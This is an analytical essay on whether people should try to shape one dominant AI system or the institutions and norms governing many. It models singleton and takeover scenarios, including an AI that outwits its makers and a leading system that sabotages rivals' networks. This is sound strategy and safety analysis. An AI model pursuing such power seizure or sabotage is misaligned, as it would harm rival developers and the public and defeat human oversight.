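# Whether to influence advanced AI through one dominant system or through institutions and social norms

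## The question and where it comes from

Many researchers, philanthropists and officials expect artificial intelligence (AI) to gain a large share of the power to shape the future, and they want that change to turn out well. Because their time and money are limited, they have to choose what to work on or fund.

One option is to shape a single AI system, or the company or state that builds it, expecting that system to end up with most of the power. An engineer who joins a leading AI company to influence the goals its models learn follows this single-system strategy. The alternative is to shape the laws, organisations, norms and values under which many AI systems and their owners act. A lawyer who drafts safety rules for every AI developer in a country follows this institutional strategy, as does a campaigner who tries to widen the public's moral concern. Some people do a little of each, so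 the question is where an additional hour or dollar does more good.

### Vinding's argument

In September 2022 the writer Magnus Vinding argued in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that many conclusions about how best to respond are compatible with the premise that AI will dominate the future. He had noticed that some people who work to prevent bad outcomes from AI move quickly from this premise to the conclusion that the best response is technical safety research (research on how to make AI systems behave as their makers intend), particularly for a "fast takeoff". In a fast takeoff, AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time. Vinding did not call this conclusion unreasonable or claim that most people in the field held it.

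Part of the problem is that the premise is vague. "AI" could mean machine-learning software, software copies of human brains, or humans who gradually upgrade their own brains until most of their intelligence counts as artificial. "Dominated" is also vague. An elected government holds most of the power in its country, and even North Korea's government falls well short of absolute power. Vinding distinguished how much power someone has from how they exercise it.

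AI dominance does not imply fast AI development either. The change could take many decades or even centuries, and Vinding thought a sudden one quite unlikely, partly because of trends in computer hardware and economic growth. That forecast now looks like the weakest part of his post. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a later paper from the research organisation Forethought, reports that the best models of early 2023 did little better than random guessing on science questions that demand reasoning, and that their successors already outscored experts with doctorates. Even if the forecast is wrong, AI dominance still does not imply fast development. Vinding also doubted that sudden change deserves the attention, even if it is unlikely, because more is at stake in it. Lock-in, a state of affairs such as a ruling set of values that becomes very hard to reverse, could also come about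 slowly, and slow change may give people a better chance of success and of avoiding accidental harm. He left open which kind of scenario deserves more effort.

Vinding's next point matters more for the choice of strategy. AI could improve rapidly without any single system getting far ahead, because machines across a whole economy could advance together. He thought this considerably more likely than one system pulling far ahead, siding with the economist Robin Hanson against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in their debate on the subject.

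Someone who agrees with Vinding that a single dominant system is unlikely might still focus on influencing one. Whoever influences such a system influences everything that follows, whereas the same effort would be dispersed in a world of countless systems. That greater influence could make up for the low probability. Vinding gave two reasons to doubt this argument. First, a person may have to identify the system in advance and could easily choose the wrong one, which reduces their expected influence. This problem applies to taking a job inside one company, but not to developing a safety technique that any developer could adopt. Second, a world of many systems may also offer concentrated ways to exert influence. Formal institutions and societal values can affect the decisions of many agents at once, because they alter the norms, laws and stable habits under which those agents deal with one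 another.

Vinding's list of overlooked options includes more than lawmaking, such as building a movement, saving money to spend later when people know more, and working on diplomatic relations and on collective knowledge and wisdom. He also said that technical safety and AI governance, which for him includes the laws that directly govern AI development, are worth pursuing. The institutional strategy as defined above includes such laws, so it covers some of the work that Vinding contrasted with his broader proposals.

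The levers he named are of different kinds. A formal institution consists of written rules and a body that applies them, such as a speed limit enforced by police and courts. The economist Douglass North (1991), in *Institutions*, counted constitutions, laws and property rights among formal rules, and taboos, customs and codes of conduct among informal constraints. Many of these constraints are social norms, unwritten rules that people follow because they expect others to follow them and to disapprove of breaches. Queueing at a bus stop is one example. Societal values are what most members of a society believe is good or right, whether or not any rule requires it, such as the view that cruelty to animals is wrong.

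Social norms can differ from the values people hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a 1972 study by Dawes in which every landlord interviewed was willing to let a flat to an unmarried couple, but guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Similarly, a campaign could persuade most AI developers that a practice is wrong and leave each of them believing that the others see nothing wrong with it. The encyclopedia also reports the philosopher Ryan Muldoon's argument that nobody has a simple way to change a norm on purpose, whereas a legislature can change a law. Advice to "influence institutions and values" therefore covers several different tasks, some much harder to do deliberately than others.

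### The view he was answering

Vinding's 2022 post named no opponent, and he doubted that anyone would explicitly disagree with its main conceptual points. But in 2018 he had responded to a specific essay, Lukas Gloor's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Gloor argued that people who want to affect the distant future don't have to predict it in detail. They only need to find something that persists and responds to events as they come. His first example was institutions. The US Constitution is still influential after more than two centuries, and the founders of the League of Nations shaped the United Nations even though they failed to prevent another world war. But he called AI "the ultimate lever". He thought a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than human experts in nearly every field, would plausibly keep its goals more stable than the principles of any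 constitution and might stay in control for millions of years. Without such an AI, he expected whatever people achieved to be diluted as their societies changed.

Accounts of how AI could go from being clever to being in control often start with an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems improving AI. The more capable the systems became, the faster they would improve. Gloor thought that AI might in this way go from below human level to vastly above it in less than a year, though he called the arguments speculative and also considered slower transitions, of years or decades, plausible. Vinding objected in *When Machines Improve Machines* that improving machines amounts to advancing the entire economy, so the real question is whether the economy can grow explosively.

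An AI with enough of a head start might gain a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined this term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. A supermarket chain has something like it on a small scale if it could undercut every shop in town until they closed, even if it never does. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the lead required depends on the period, since a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

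If the holder of such an advantage uses it, the result may be a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A working national government does roughly this inside its borders, but nobody does it for the whole world. The concept covers much more than rule by a machine. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would qualify, and even a moral code could, if it spread everywhere and its followers rewarded one another for keeping it. The institutional strategy could therefore end in a singleton, and a person can expect a singleton without expecting an AI system to be in charge of it.

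Gloor's essay commits him less firmly to a single system than its reputation as the opposing position suggests. His definition of an AI-dominated future explicitly allows AI "to be distributed over several interacting systems", and he left open whether a narrow, targeted approach or a broader one works better. The proposals at the end of the essay are about raising awareness of certain values, including concern for animals and for the suffering of unfamiliar kinds of minds, although he added that this may matter most among groups likely to control an AI's goals. However, most of his argument is about one AI that protects its goals, outwits its makers and becomes more powerful than all its competitors, and he wrote in a footnote that a strong case can be made for focusing on singleton outcomes.

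Vinding (2018) criticized that mixture in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*. He objected that Gloor's essay moved back and forth between a broad claim, that people should try to affect a future in which biological humans no longer dominate, and a much narrower focus on rapid growth driven mostly by software. He could accept the broad claim, which he thought hardly differed from saying that the long-term future matters. He acknowledged that Gloor had not written that a small set of AI systems would determine everything, but insisted that the argument relied on a scenario of that sort, which he considered highly unlikely. He agreed with nearly all of Gloor's practical proposals. The two men disagree less than their titles suggest, and mainly over how much priority the scenario of one dominant system deserves.

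Gloor and Vinding both want to reduce suffering, and that concern affects which futures they fear. Vinding, in *Thoughts on AI pause*, considers terrible outcomes under human control about as urgent as terrible outcomes under AI control. He cites Brian Tomasik, who gave only a 52 percent probability that human-controlled AI would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI. But the choice of strategy does not depend on these views. People who care mainly about human survival, prosperity or liberty must also decide where to put limited effort, and Gloor addressed his essay both to people who hope for the best futures and to those who want to avert the worst.

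### What "one system" can mean

People who say that power will end up in one place often have different places in mind. The most literal candidate is a single trained model, which is a large file of numbers that can run on many computers at once. Gloor stressed that software is easy to copy, and every copy of a model carries the effects of the same training, so whoever shapes that training influences all the copies. But the copies may work for many owners who want incompatible things, so the use of one model everywhere would not show that the model, or anyone, is in control.

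An AI developer may run several models and replace each of them within months, so influence over this year's model may not carry over to next year's, while influence over the company's board or working habits might. Companies also answer to states. The AI researcher Paul Christiano commented in *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, that an economically dominant firm seemed much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start stealing the world's resources without serious repercussions. He made an exception for a rapid and unexpected jump in capability. His comment is an informed guess, but if it is right, a company can lead the industry without ending up in power.

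Other writers mean a dominant state. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, claims that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, and that the United States must therefore win. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* observes that writers who favour such a race seldom speak of a "decisive strategic advantage". They prefer phrases such as "robust military superiority", which can make their claim look more modest than Bostrom's. A dominant state might own dozens of rival AI systems. Its courts, elections and laws would then offer ways to influence all of them, so the institutional strategy would still be available within that state.

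The last meaning is a few people who command AI. Bostrom listed a state, an elite group and an individual as separate possible holders of a decisive advantage. The atomic bomb illustrates why the distinction matters. In KatjaGrace's discussion, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world in 1945 if it had used its few bombs without scruple. Another doubted this because the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory and industry. KatjaGrace thought it was plausible for the country but that any small group involved would have struggled to do the same. Small groups have so far needed soldiers, officials and engineers who could refuse to help. AI that did those people's work would weaken that check, so history may be a poor guide to what a small group with AI could do.

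Evidence about human rulers is also a poor guide to how machines would behave. *Superintelligence* argues that the considerations that might deter a human organisation from using its advantage to form a singleton would restrain an AI less. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) summarises this argument, then objects that an AI would not necessarily want power over the world. If either point holds, a country's past restraint with a new weapon is weak evidence of what an AI would do. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) treat a national race to superintelligence as a source of three separate dangers: war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and damage to liberal democracy. A state could avoid war and keep control of its AI but still damage its democracy.

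A measurement that puts one company a year ahead of its rivals is evidence only about developers. It doesn't show whether that company's next model will have the same goals as the current one, whether the company's government will leave it in charge, or who within the company would give the orders. Even in a close race among five companies, one state could still hold all the power if all five are subject to its laws.

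## The case for betting on one system, put as a calculation

People who think a single dominant system is unlikely, but bet on it because it would offer so much influence, are like someone who buys a lottery ticket because the prize is unusually large.

Gloor gave the fullest reasons for thinking the prize is that large. He expected a superintelligent AI to settle space faster and more efficiently than humans would, so more would be at stake in a future it controlled than in any other. He thought that what altruists could achieve in the other futures was comparatively "capped". He also expected a few rare scenarios to account for most future suffering, much as a few very large wars account for most war deaths. He knew that this could sound Pascalian, meaning that a tiny chance of an enormous outcome outweighs everything else. He answered that superhuman AI and space settlement are realistic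 developments that need no new physics. Vinding replied that a Bugatti in the Stone Age would not have broken any laws of nature either. Whether the wager is Pascalian depends on how small the chance is, and writing the wager out as a calculation shows what chance would be too small.

### The formula and a worked example

Let C be the chance that one system gains decisive power. Let q be the chance, if that happens, that the winner is the system a person worked on, and let s be the improvement that the work brings if it is. Improvements are measurable in percentage points on a scale from 0, a worthless future, to 100, the best achievable one. The single-system strategy is then worth

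C × q × s.

The institutional strategy has some effect whether or not a winner emerges. Call its effect d if power stays distributed and c if power becomes concentrated. It is worth

(1 − C) × d + C × c.

The last term is there because laws and values can influence who builds the winning system and what those people want from it.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that s is 1%, d is 0.1% and c is 0.05%, so that work on the right system does ten times as much good as institutional work does in a distributed world. If C is 0.2, the institutional strategy is worth 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09 percentage points. The single-system strategy is worth 0.2 × q, so the two break even at q = 0.45, which is almost an even chance of having picked the winner. If C is 0.5, they break even at q = 0.15. If C is 0.05, q would have to be 1.95, which is impossible for a probability, so the single-system strategy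 loses even for someone who is certain to pick the winner.

In general, the break-even value is

q = (d/s) × (1 − C)/C + c/s.

The fraction (1 − C)/C is the odds against concentration. These odds are 4 to 1 when C is 0.2 and 19 to 1 when C is 0.05, so the required q rises steeply as C falls.

Only the ratios between s, d and c affect the result. A single engineer or lawyer is unlikely to improve the whole future by 1% or even 0.1%, but the break-even points would be the same if all three numbers were a million times smaller. The assumed ratio of ten between s and d matters as much as C does. With C at 0.2, a q of 0.045 is enough if s is 10%, but no value of q is enough if s is 0.3%. Two people who agree on the likelihood of a single winner can therefore still disagree about what to do.

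### Terms missing from the first formula

The first formula understates the value of the single-system strategy because it assigns no value to the strategy unless its system wins outright. An AI company with a fifth of the market affects many people, so an employee who makes its models more honest does some good even if four rivals survive. Suppose this kind of work is worth 0.05% in a distributed world. At C = 0.2, it adds 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 percentage points, and break-even q falls from 0.45 to 0.25.

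| C | Value of institutional strategy (percentage points) | Break-even q, winner only | Break-even q, with credit for a share of a distributed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0975 | none | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.075 | 0.0625 |

The correction helps the single-system strategy most when concentration is unlikely, which is also when the case for the strategy is otherwise weak. But much of the strategy's value then comes from ordinary influence over one large company among several, so the original argument about an all-powerful winner no longer supports it.

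The calculation can also include Gloor's claim about stakes. If a future under one AI contains ten times as much that could go well or badly, both s and c should be multiplied by ten. Under the first formula, this lowers break-even q from 0.45 to 0.09 at C = 0.2, and even at C = 0.05 it is 0.24. The wager is most persuasive under this assumption. But however high the stakes, break-even q never falls below c/s, which is 0.05 in the example, because institutional work also influences the high-stakes future.

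Vinding rejected the tenfold difference itself. He argued that humans with near-optimal software and very fast spaceships could settle space on a similar scale and would be just as able to fill it with suffering. His example was a growth race between the United States and China that continues beyond Earth. If he is right, concentrated and distributed futures have similar stakes, and the multiplier is close to one.

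The value s is an average over good and bad results, but it looks like a gain, so the possibility of doing harm is easy to overlook. Suppose that a project to shape a system's goals has a 60% chance of improving the outcome by 3 points and a 40% chance of worsening it by 2. The average is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1 point, the value of s used above. If the chances are 50-50 instead, the average falls to half a point, and break-even q at C = 0.2 doubles to 0.9. A modest overestimate of one's own competence can therefore undo the case. A dominant system's power also increases the damage if the work fails, just as it increases the gain if the work succeeds. Gloor described one such failure, in which an AI's makers get its values partly right, so that it fills space with sentient minds but fails to assess accurately whether they are happy. With no rival able to stop the AI, nobody could correct the error.

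Laws and movements can also do harm, so d and c are averages too. But a distributed world usually gives other people more chances to notice a mistake and act differently.

### Whether the winner has to be known in advance

For someone who develops and publishes a safety technique, q becomes the chance that the eventual winner uses it, whoever that winner is.

Suppose that four developers are equally likely to win. An employee of one of them has a q of 0.25. If there is a 60% chance that the winner, whoever it is, would adopt a published technique, the technique's inventor has a q of 0.6. The inventor's s may be smaller, because a general technique fits each system less well than work done inside its developer. But even if s is halved from 1% to 0.5%, q × s is 0.3 percentage points for the inventor, compared with 0.25 for the employee. The technique can also do good in a distributed world,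 where several developers may use it.

This is the best answer to the objection that nobody can predict which system will dominate, although it works by giving up the focus on one system. It also makes adoption the difficult part, because developers under competitive pressure may refuse a technique that makes their models slower or more expensive, and a secretive project may never try it. A law requiring the technique would make adoption more likely, so the inventor's success may depend on people who follow the institutional strategy.

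A person could also try to avoid guessing the winner by spreading their effort over several developers. Whether this helps depends on how much improvement each extra hour of work produces. If twice the effort always produces twice the improvement, a person who divides their time equally among the four developers brings a quarter of the improvement to each. Some of their work is then certain to reach the winner, but the expected value is the same as before. If one developer is also more likely than the others to win, spreading the effort is worse than concentrating on that developer.

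The result changes if returns diminish. Suppose a quarter of the effort brings half the improvement, as when the first safety expert on a team matters more than the fourth. Working on all four developers then improves the eventual winner by 0.5%, twice the expected 0.25% from working on one. Some kinds of influence have increasing returns instead. A quarter of the votes needed to control a board may achieve nothing, so an investor who buys that many in each of four companies could control none of them.

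The two strategies themselves can also have diminishing returns, in which case the best plan is usually a mixture. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with social impact, favoured a combination in his talk *Making Sense of Long-Term Indirect Effects* (2016). He listed targeted work on existential risk and the promotion of peace and wisdom among the most promising options.

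A higher q may come with a lower s. A start-up with ten employees may listen carefully to an outsider's advice but have little chance of winning, while the industry leader has a better chance but is harder to influence. Anyone who combines the leader's q with the start-up's s will overestimate the strategy's value. Waiting for a clear leader has a similar drawback, because the leader's plans and habits may be hard to change by then.

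### Vinding's attack on the numbers

In his 2018 critique of Gloor, Vinding mainly argued that C is very small. He thought Gloor's argument confused intelligence as cognitive ability with intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in general. Achieving goals also takes energy, machines, materials and the cooperation of many people. Most machines and power sources already reach 15 to 40 percent of their maximum physical efficiency, he noted, so their efficiency can't double more than a couple of times. Computing power had grown exponentially for decades while economic growth had modestly declined. He saw no reason why one system should outdo a whole civilisation whose members could use their own specialised software against a rogue machine. He also doubted that people would have only one try at building a superintelligent AI, because many slightly less capable test models would come first.

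The distinction is useful, but the evidence he drew on is weaker than it looks, because a decisive advantage depends on how a system compares with its rivals. It could overpower them through weapons, persuasion or control of computer networks without making any engine more efficient, and one actor could grow at the expense of the others even if the whole economy grew slowly.

Vinding then put the disagreement into numbers. If Gloor's scenario requires eight steps, its probability is the product of each step's probability given the steps before it. Vinding assigned Gloor probabilities between 0.93 and 0.99, which multiply to about 0.77. His own ranged from 0.01 to 0.4 and multiply to about one in 25 million. Giving every step a probability of 0.5 yields about 0.004, and giving every step 0.75 yields about 0.1. Vinding said he had picked the exact numbers more or less at random, although their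 approximate range reflected where he thought the two men stood.

If these results are used as C in the first formula and the example's other numbers stay the same, the bet ranges from easy to justify to impossible to justify. At 0.77, a q of 0.08 is enough. At 0.1, q has to be 0.95. At 0.004, even a person certain to pick the winner would need an s of about 25% instead of 1%. At Vinding's own figure, no improvement would be large enough to justify the bet. He concluded that even credences significantly closer to Gloor's than to his own would not justify letting this scenario dominate all others.

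That conclusion is too strong. First, a 10% chance of the scenario could justify a great deal of work if s is much larger than d, and Vinding's multiplication leaves out how much the work would achieve. Second, his product estimates the probability of Gloor's full scenario, which must be smaller than C. The full scenario requires an AI that is indifferent to human wellbeing and settles space, whereas C includes obedient systems that win and stay on Earth. Third, Vinding didn't specify the eight steps, so a reader can't check whether the scenario needs all of them. The product is also very sensitive to small differences in the steps' probabilities. Lowering each from 0.75 to 0.5 makes it about 25 times smaller. The calculation shows well how two reasonable-sounding people can reach estimates millions of times apart, but it is poor evidence about who is right.

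Vinding's remarks on the other quantities have held up better. On s, he expected programmers to work hard to make software do what people want, with or without altruists, and asked how much altruists would add. This matters because s should include only improvement that would not have happened anyway. He also cited Robin Hanson's view that an AI's values could drift even if it were designed to protect them. Such drift would reduce how long any improvement lasted.

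On c, Vinding pointed to Christianity, Islam, communism and liberalism as ideas that had shaped history as much as important technologies had, and suggested that influencing ideas might be the best way to influence technology. Gloor had earlier noted a limit to this: if researchers can't give an AI the values they intend, the public's values may not affect its goals at all. So the value of a moral campaign in a concentrated world partly depends on the success of technical safety research. Here the strategies make each other more valuable, although the calculation treats them as rivals.

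### The case for preparing for many systems

In 2017 another critic agreed that a single superintelligence might take control but denied that people should expect this by default. The critic thought further gains in intelligence might become steadily harder to achieve, as they often do in research. The critic also had the intuition that if superintelligence comes too slowly for one agent to outrun everyone, it comes too slowly for three or four to do so, and will therefore either spread widely or not arrive at all. That last step is doubtful, because an industry can be out of reach for most firms without having a single winner. Two companies, for example, build most of the world's large passenger jets.

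The critic mainly complained that research groups and public discussion had concentrated on getting one system right and had paid far less attention to worlds in which many systems compete. The evidence was informal and included Amazon review counts of 319 for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and 30 for Hanson's *The Age of Em*, which describes an economy of copied human minds. Still, the first few researchers on a neglected problem may achieve more than the next few on a crowded one, so neglect is a reason to expect a higher d. The critic recommended game theory and mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that lead self-interested agents to produce good results. Because such work depends little on who the agents are, its findings could apply to many possible futures.

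One reader asked whether a rough calculation would make the argument more concrete. The critic thought it would not, because the values were too ill-defined and the answer depended entirely on whether futures with many agents were more likely and more neglected. In the terms used here, those two claims cover C and part of d, but they leave out q and how much a successful effort would achieve in each case. A person could therefore accept both claims and still prefer the single-system strategy.

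Another participant in the discussion also thought that one dominant superintelligence was unlikely, but didn't see why this should make technical safety research less important. People want an AI system to do what they intend whether it has no rivals or thousands. The number of rivals only changes how well a safe system must compete with unsafe ones. The critic answered that with no runaway leader, people could test many prototypes and discard the bad ones. More importantly, well-designed systems could still end up in arms races, just as human groups with good intentions sometimes go to war because they don't trust each other. This second point is persuasive, because an AI that faithfully serves its owner doesn't prevent conflict between owners. A distributed world therefore leaves work for institutions even if every developer solves its technical problems.

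### Broad and targeted efforts

Philosophers had asked a more general form of the question some years earlier. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) argued that what matters most is how our descendants develop over millions of years and beyond, and distinguished broad from targeted attempts to influence this. A talk from the same year, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (Beckstead, 2013), described targeted attempts as work on specific pivotal challenges, and broad ones as work on humanity's capacity to meet many possible challenges.

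The distinction between targeted and broad work is different from the one between the two AI strategies. *Planning For A Distant Future* (2018), a blog post that passes on the journalist Dylan Matthews's summary of Beckstead's examples, lists nuclear disarmament, cutting carbon emissions and technical research on friendly AI among the most targeted ideas. Disarmament and emission cuts both rely heavily on laws and treaties. Similarly, a law that makes AI developers test their models is institutional and targeted, while better schooling is broad. Evidence for broad work therefore doesn't automatically support AI regulation, nor does evidence for targeted work automatically support a bet on one company.

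The usual argument for broad work relies on historical examples. EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* repeats Beckstead's example of someone in 1500 who reads about telephones in a novel and wants future people to communicate quickly over long distances. It would be pointless for that person to draft telephone designs, and more sensible to become a teacher or defend science against its political and religious enemies. Tomasik imagined an altruist in 1800 who would almost certainly have picked the wrong specific issue but might rightly have valued peace, reflection and good institutions. The writer Gwern Branwen imagined an Englishman of 1500 who worries about the end of humanity and so devotes his life to studying the Devil.

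In all three stories q × s is practically zero. Tomasik's altruist and Branwen's Englishman choose the wrong problem, while Beckstead's reader has the right technology in mind but knows far too little to help build it. The stories apply less to the present, when AI companies exist, publish research and hire staff. Choosing among them is more like choosing a telephone company after the first calls than designing a telephone in 1500. The EA Forum article summarises a related objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, that most of today's risk to humanity's survival comes from technologies people have developed since about the mid-twentieth century, so targeted work can achieve far more now than in earlier centuries.

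Ord also observed that broad work receives tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work. His comparison covers broad efforts in general, so it is compatible with the view of the 2017 critic, who considered work on worlds with many AI systems neglected because few people study competition among future AI systems. The institutional strategy includes some crowded work and some very sparse work, so no single value of d fits all of it.

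Beckstead himself became somewhat less sceptical of targeted work over time, Wiblin (2017) reports in *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction*. By the time of the interview, he was helping to choose grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy. He found the case for preventing global catastrophes more straightforward than the case for improving the choices people make at critical moments. He divided such improvements into better individual judgement, better collective judgement, and a change in whose values carry weight. But he was not recommending a bet on one developer, and the careers he encouraged included technical training in machine learning and government jobs relevant to AI.

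### Lasting effects without a single winner

If achievements outside the AI scenarios fade over time, as Gloor expected, d is tiny over the whole future, and the calculation easily favors the wager. But *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, argues that values, institutions and the distribution of power could all become locked in during the coming century, and that people can improve the long-term future by influencing them.

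Its target is Bostrom's rule of thumb "Maxipok", which tells altruists to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is humanity's premature extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. The paper divides the value of an action into two parts. If the action changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe from P to P′, and the value of the future without catastrophe from K to K′, the total gain is

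(P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K).

The first part is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from a better future if no catastrophe occurs. In the paper's main example, governments can form a strong world government that lowers the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero but makes all of the future 5% worse by reducing cultural diversity and increasing authoritarian control. With K at 100, the first part is +1 and the second is −5. The total is −4, but following Maxipok would still mean forming the world government.

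Maxipok would be safe if futures came in only two kinds, nearly worthless and nearly ideal, with hardly anything in between. The wager also looks best in such a world, since small improvements to a society of many agents would then count for little. The paper considers three reasons to expect this all-or-nothing pattern:

- Any decent civilisation might eventually converge on the best way to live. The paper replies that a permanent dictator could learn what is good and not care.
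- Value might have a ceiling that most surviving civilisations would come close to. The paper replies that badness seems to have no matching floor, so some futures could still be terrible to very different degrees.
- The best uses of resources might be vastly better than nearly all others. The paper is agnostic about this.

It then offers a reply that works even if the third claim is true. Different groups may divide the future's resources. If one group uses its share ideally and the rest waste theirs, the value of the future depends on the size of that share, and could fall anywhere between nothing and the maximum. Slightly increasing the influence of people with better values would then slightly improve the result. In the calculation, d can therefore be well above zero even with no winner.

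Those improvements count over the very long term only if they last, and the paper describes two ways they could. An AI tasked with enforcing a constitution could copy itself, store backups in many places and check its current goals against the originals, so that the constitution might survive indefinitely. And if groups divide up space, the distances between stars may make each territory so easy to defend that the first division becomes permanent. Neither mechanism exists yet, and the paper's estimate that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction is untested. But if an AI can preserve its own goals for millions of years, as Gloor believed, it could presumably preserve a law for as long, so his argument for a durable s also supports a durable d.

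This doesn't make the institutional strategy better. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists several events that could have permanent effects, including the goals that developers give to the first AI systems with human-level abilities, the first legal rules for digital minds, and the design of a world government. Mistakes in permanent institutions, such as a world government, would be as hard to undo as mistakes in a dominant AI. The paper suggests putting reauthorisation clauses into major treaties, so that governments have to approve the rules again after a set period. Such clauses would let governments drop a bad rule before it became permanent, but they might also drop a good one.

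## Theories and models of whether one actor pulls ahead

The calculation depends on C, the chance that one system gains decisive power, and C has no established value. Most arguments about C are about growth, and whether an early advantage in AI would widen as the technology improved or rivals would catch up.

### One project against the rest of the world

Bostrom argues for a single winner by comparing how long the takeoff lasts with how far the leading project is ahead of the next one. The takeoff could be fast (minutes, hours or days), moderate (months or years) or slow (decades or centuries). Countries that built nuclear weapons and long-range rockets reached each milestone years or even decades apart, and Bostrom expected comparable gaps between AI projects. A project with a one-year lead would finish a week-long takeoff before the runner-up started, but several projects would probably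 go through a thirty-year takeoff together. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, so he considered a singleton likely unless the projects collaborated extensively beforehand.

Yudkowsky had defended a more extreme view in his 2008 debate with Hanson. A human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet humans dominate the planet. He argued from this evolutionary history that a modest change in design might produce an enormous change in power. He also expected an AI to think at the speed of computer hardware, so that a round of self-improvement might take hours or less. Current systems are much slower. Large language models produce at most a few thousand word fragments per second, and developers often spend months training a successor.

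Hanson instead attributed the human lead over other primates to people copying one another's inventions, so that each generation starts with the accumulated tricks of all the earlier ones. He took "intelligence" to be a name for being good at many mental tasks, and thought this required thousands of specialised parts that engineers would have to improve one by one. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, Hanson asked how a single project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could improve those parts faster than everyone else combined. He argued that feedback alone would not explain it, because better software also helps programmers outside the project. Secrecy would not explain it either, because a project that keeps its improvements from rivals also gives up the sales that would have paid for its growth. Hanson compared Bostrom's readers to someone in the year 1000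 who hears that "industry" is coming and involves iron and coal, and who pictures a blacksmith forging an industry by himself and threatening a city with it.

The economic half of this reply has held up better than the technical half. Hanson had spent nine years as an AI researcher without seeing a choice of overall design make a huge difference, and he thought software might need centuries to rival human abilities. But large language models acquire many abilities from one training process, so a single better method can improve translation, programming and legal reasoning at once, which undermines the claim that engineers have to improve intelligence part by part. His economic argument still holds because an AI company's competitors also use AI to speed up their research. The company pulls ahead only to the extent that its AI helps it more than theirs helps them.

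### How much a lead is worth

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has argued that even a slow takeoff could give one actor a decisive strategic advantage, although Bostrom's comparison seems to imply that it would leave power distributed. The advantage depends on how much technology changes during the lead, the time by which the most capable developer is ahead of the next one. An army from 1925 would have had little chance against one from 1945, and a two-year lead could produce a gap of the same length. If AI made technology advance ten times faster than before for a decade, a country with that lead would have weapons and factories that its rivals would have needed twenty years to develop at the old pace.

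The example works only if the lead stays at two years. If copying also becomes ten times faster, because a follower's AI can study a rival's product and work out how to build it, the lead shrinks to about ten weeks. Those ten weeks equal two years of progress at the old pace, and countries have often been two years behind in some technology without being conquered. Whether one actor pulls ahead therefore depends largely on whether AI speeds up copying as much as invention.

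A rough condition for one system to get far ahead follows from this: the time in which its capability doubles must be much shorter than its lead. If the leader and the follower grow exponentially at the same rate, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(lead ÷ doubling time).

A three-month lead makes the leader about 1.2 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, 8 times if it doubles every month, and about 8,000 times if it doubles every week. Two people could therefore agree on who is ahead and by how many weeks, but disagree about whether the lead matters because they expect different growth rates.

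The formula leaves several things out. "Twice as capable" has no settled meaning, and nobody knows how much more capable than its rivals an AI would have to be to dominate the world. An AI that finds eight times as many software flaws as its rival might be far more dangerous, or its rival might already have found the flaws that matter. Growth also comes in steps. If training a new model takes three to six months, a developer with a three-month lead can complete at most one extra generation before the follower reaches the point where the leader started. But engineers can change a finished model's tools and instructions in days, and a system that learned continuously from its own work might not need retraining at all.

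If progress gets harder as it goes on, a lead of a fixed number of months becomes a smaller relative advantage. Suppose capability grows by one unit each month instead of doubling. After a year, a developer three months ahead is at 12 and its rival is at 9, so the leader is a third more capable. After five years they are at 60 and 57, and the leader is about 5% more capable.

The leader also has to turn capability into control before the lead runs out. Winning elections takes years, and earning enough money to outbid every competitor for staff and computer chips would probably take more than a few months. A cyberattack could be quicker. A system that got into its rivals' networks could delete their models, or plant small errors in their code that engineers would struggle to find. Whether this works depends on the defenders' own AI, which in a close race is only slightly less capable than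 the attacker's.

Rivals who saw the danger could also join forces, as players of a strategy board game often do against whoever is winning. A leader who could beat any single rival may lose to three of them together. But the rivals would have to notice in time and trust each other enough to cooperate, and with a doubling time of a week, they might not have the chance to do either.

### Outgrowing everyone else

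An actor might also come to dominate through faster economic growth, without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson explored this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which sets aside military force. He described his conclusions as tentative.

When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes don't change. If American output is eight times British output and both double every thirty years, American output will still be eight times as large in a century. Davidson thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work, could change this. Today a country that gets richer does not automatically get more workers. With AGI, it could spend its extra output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to pay for still more of them. Growth would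 then speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

He represents the faster growth with the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t).

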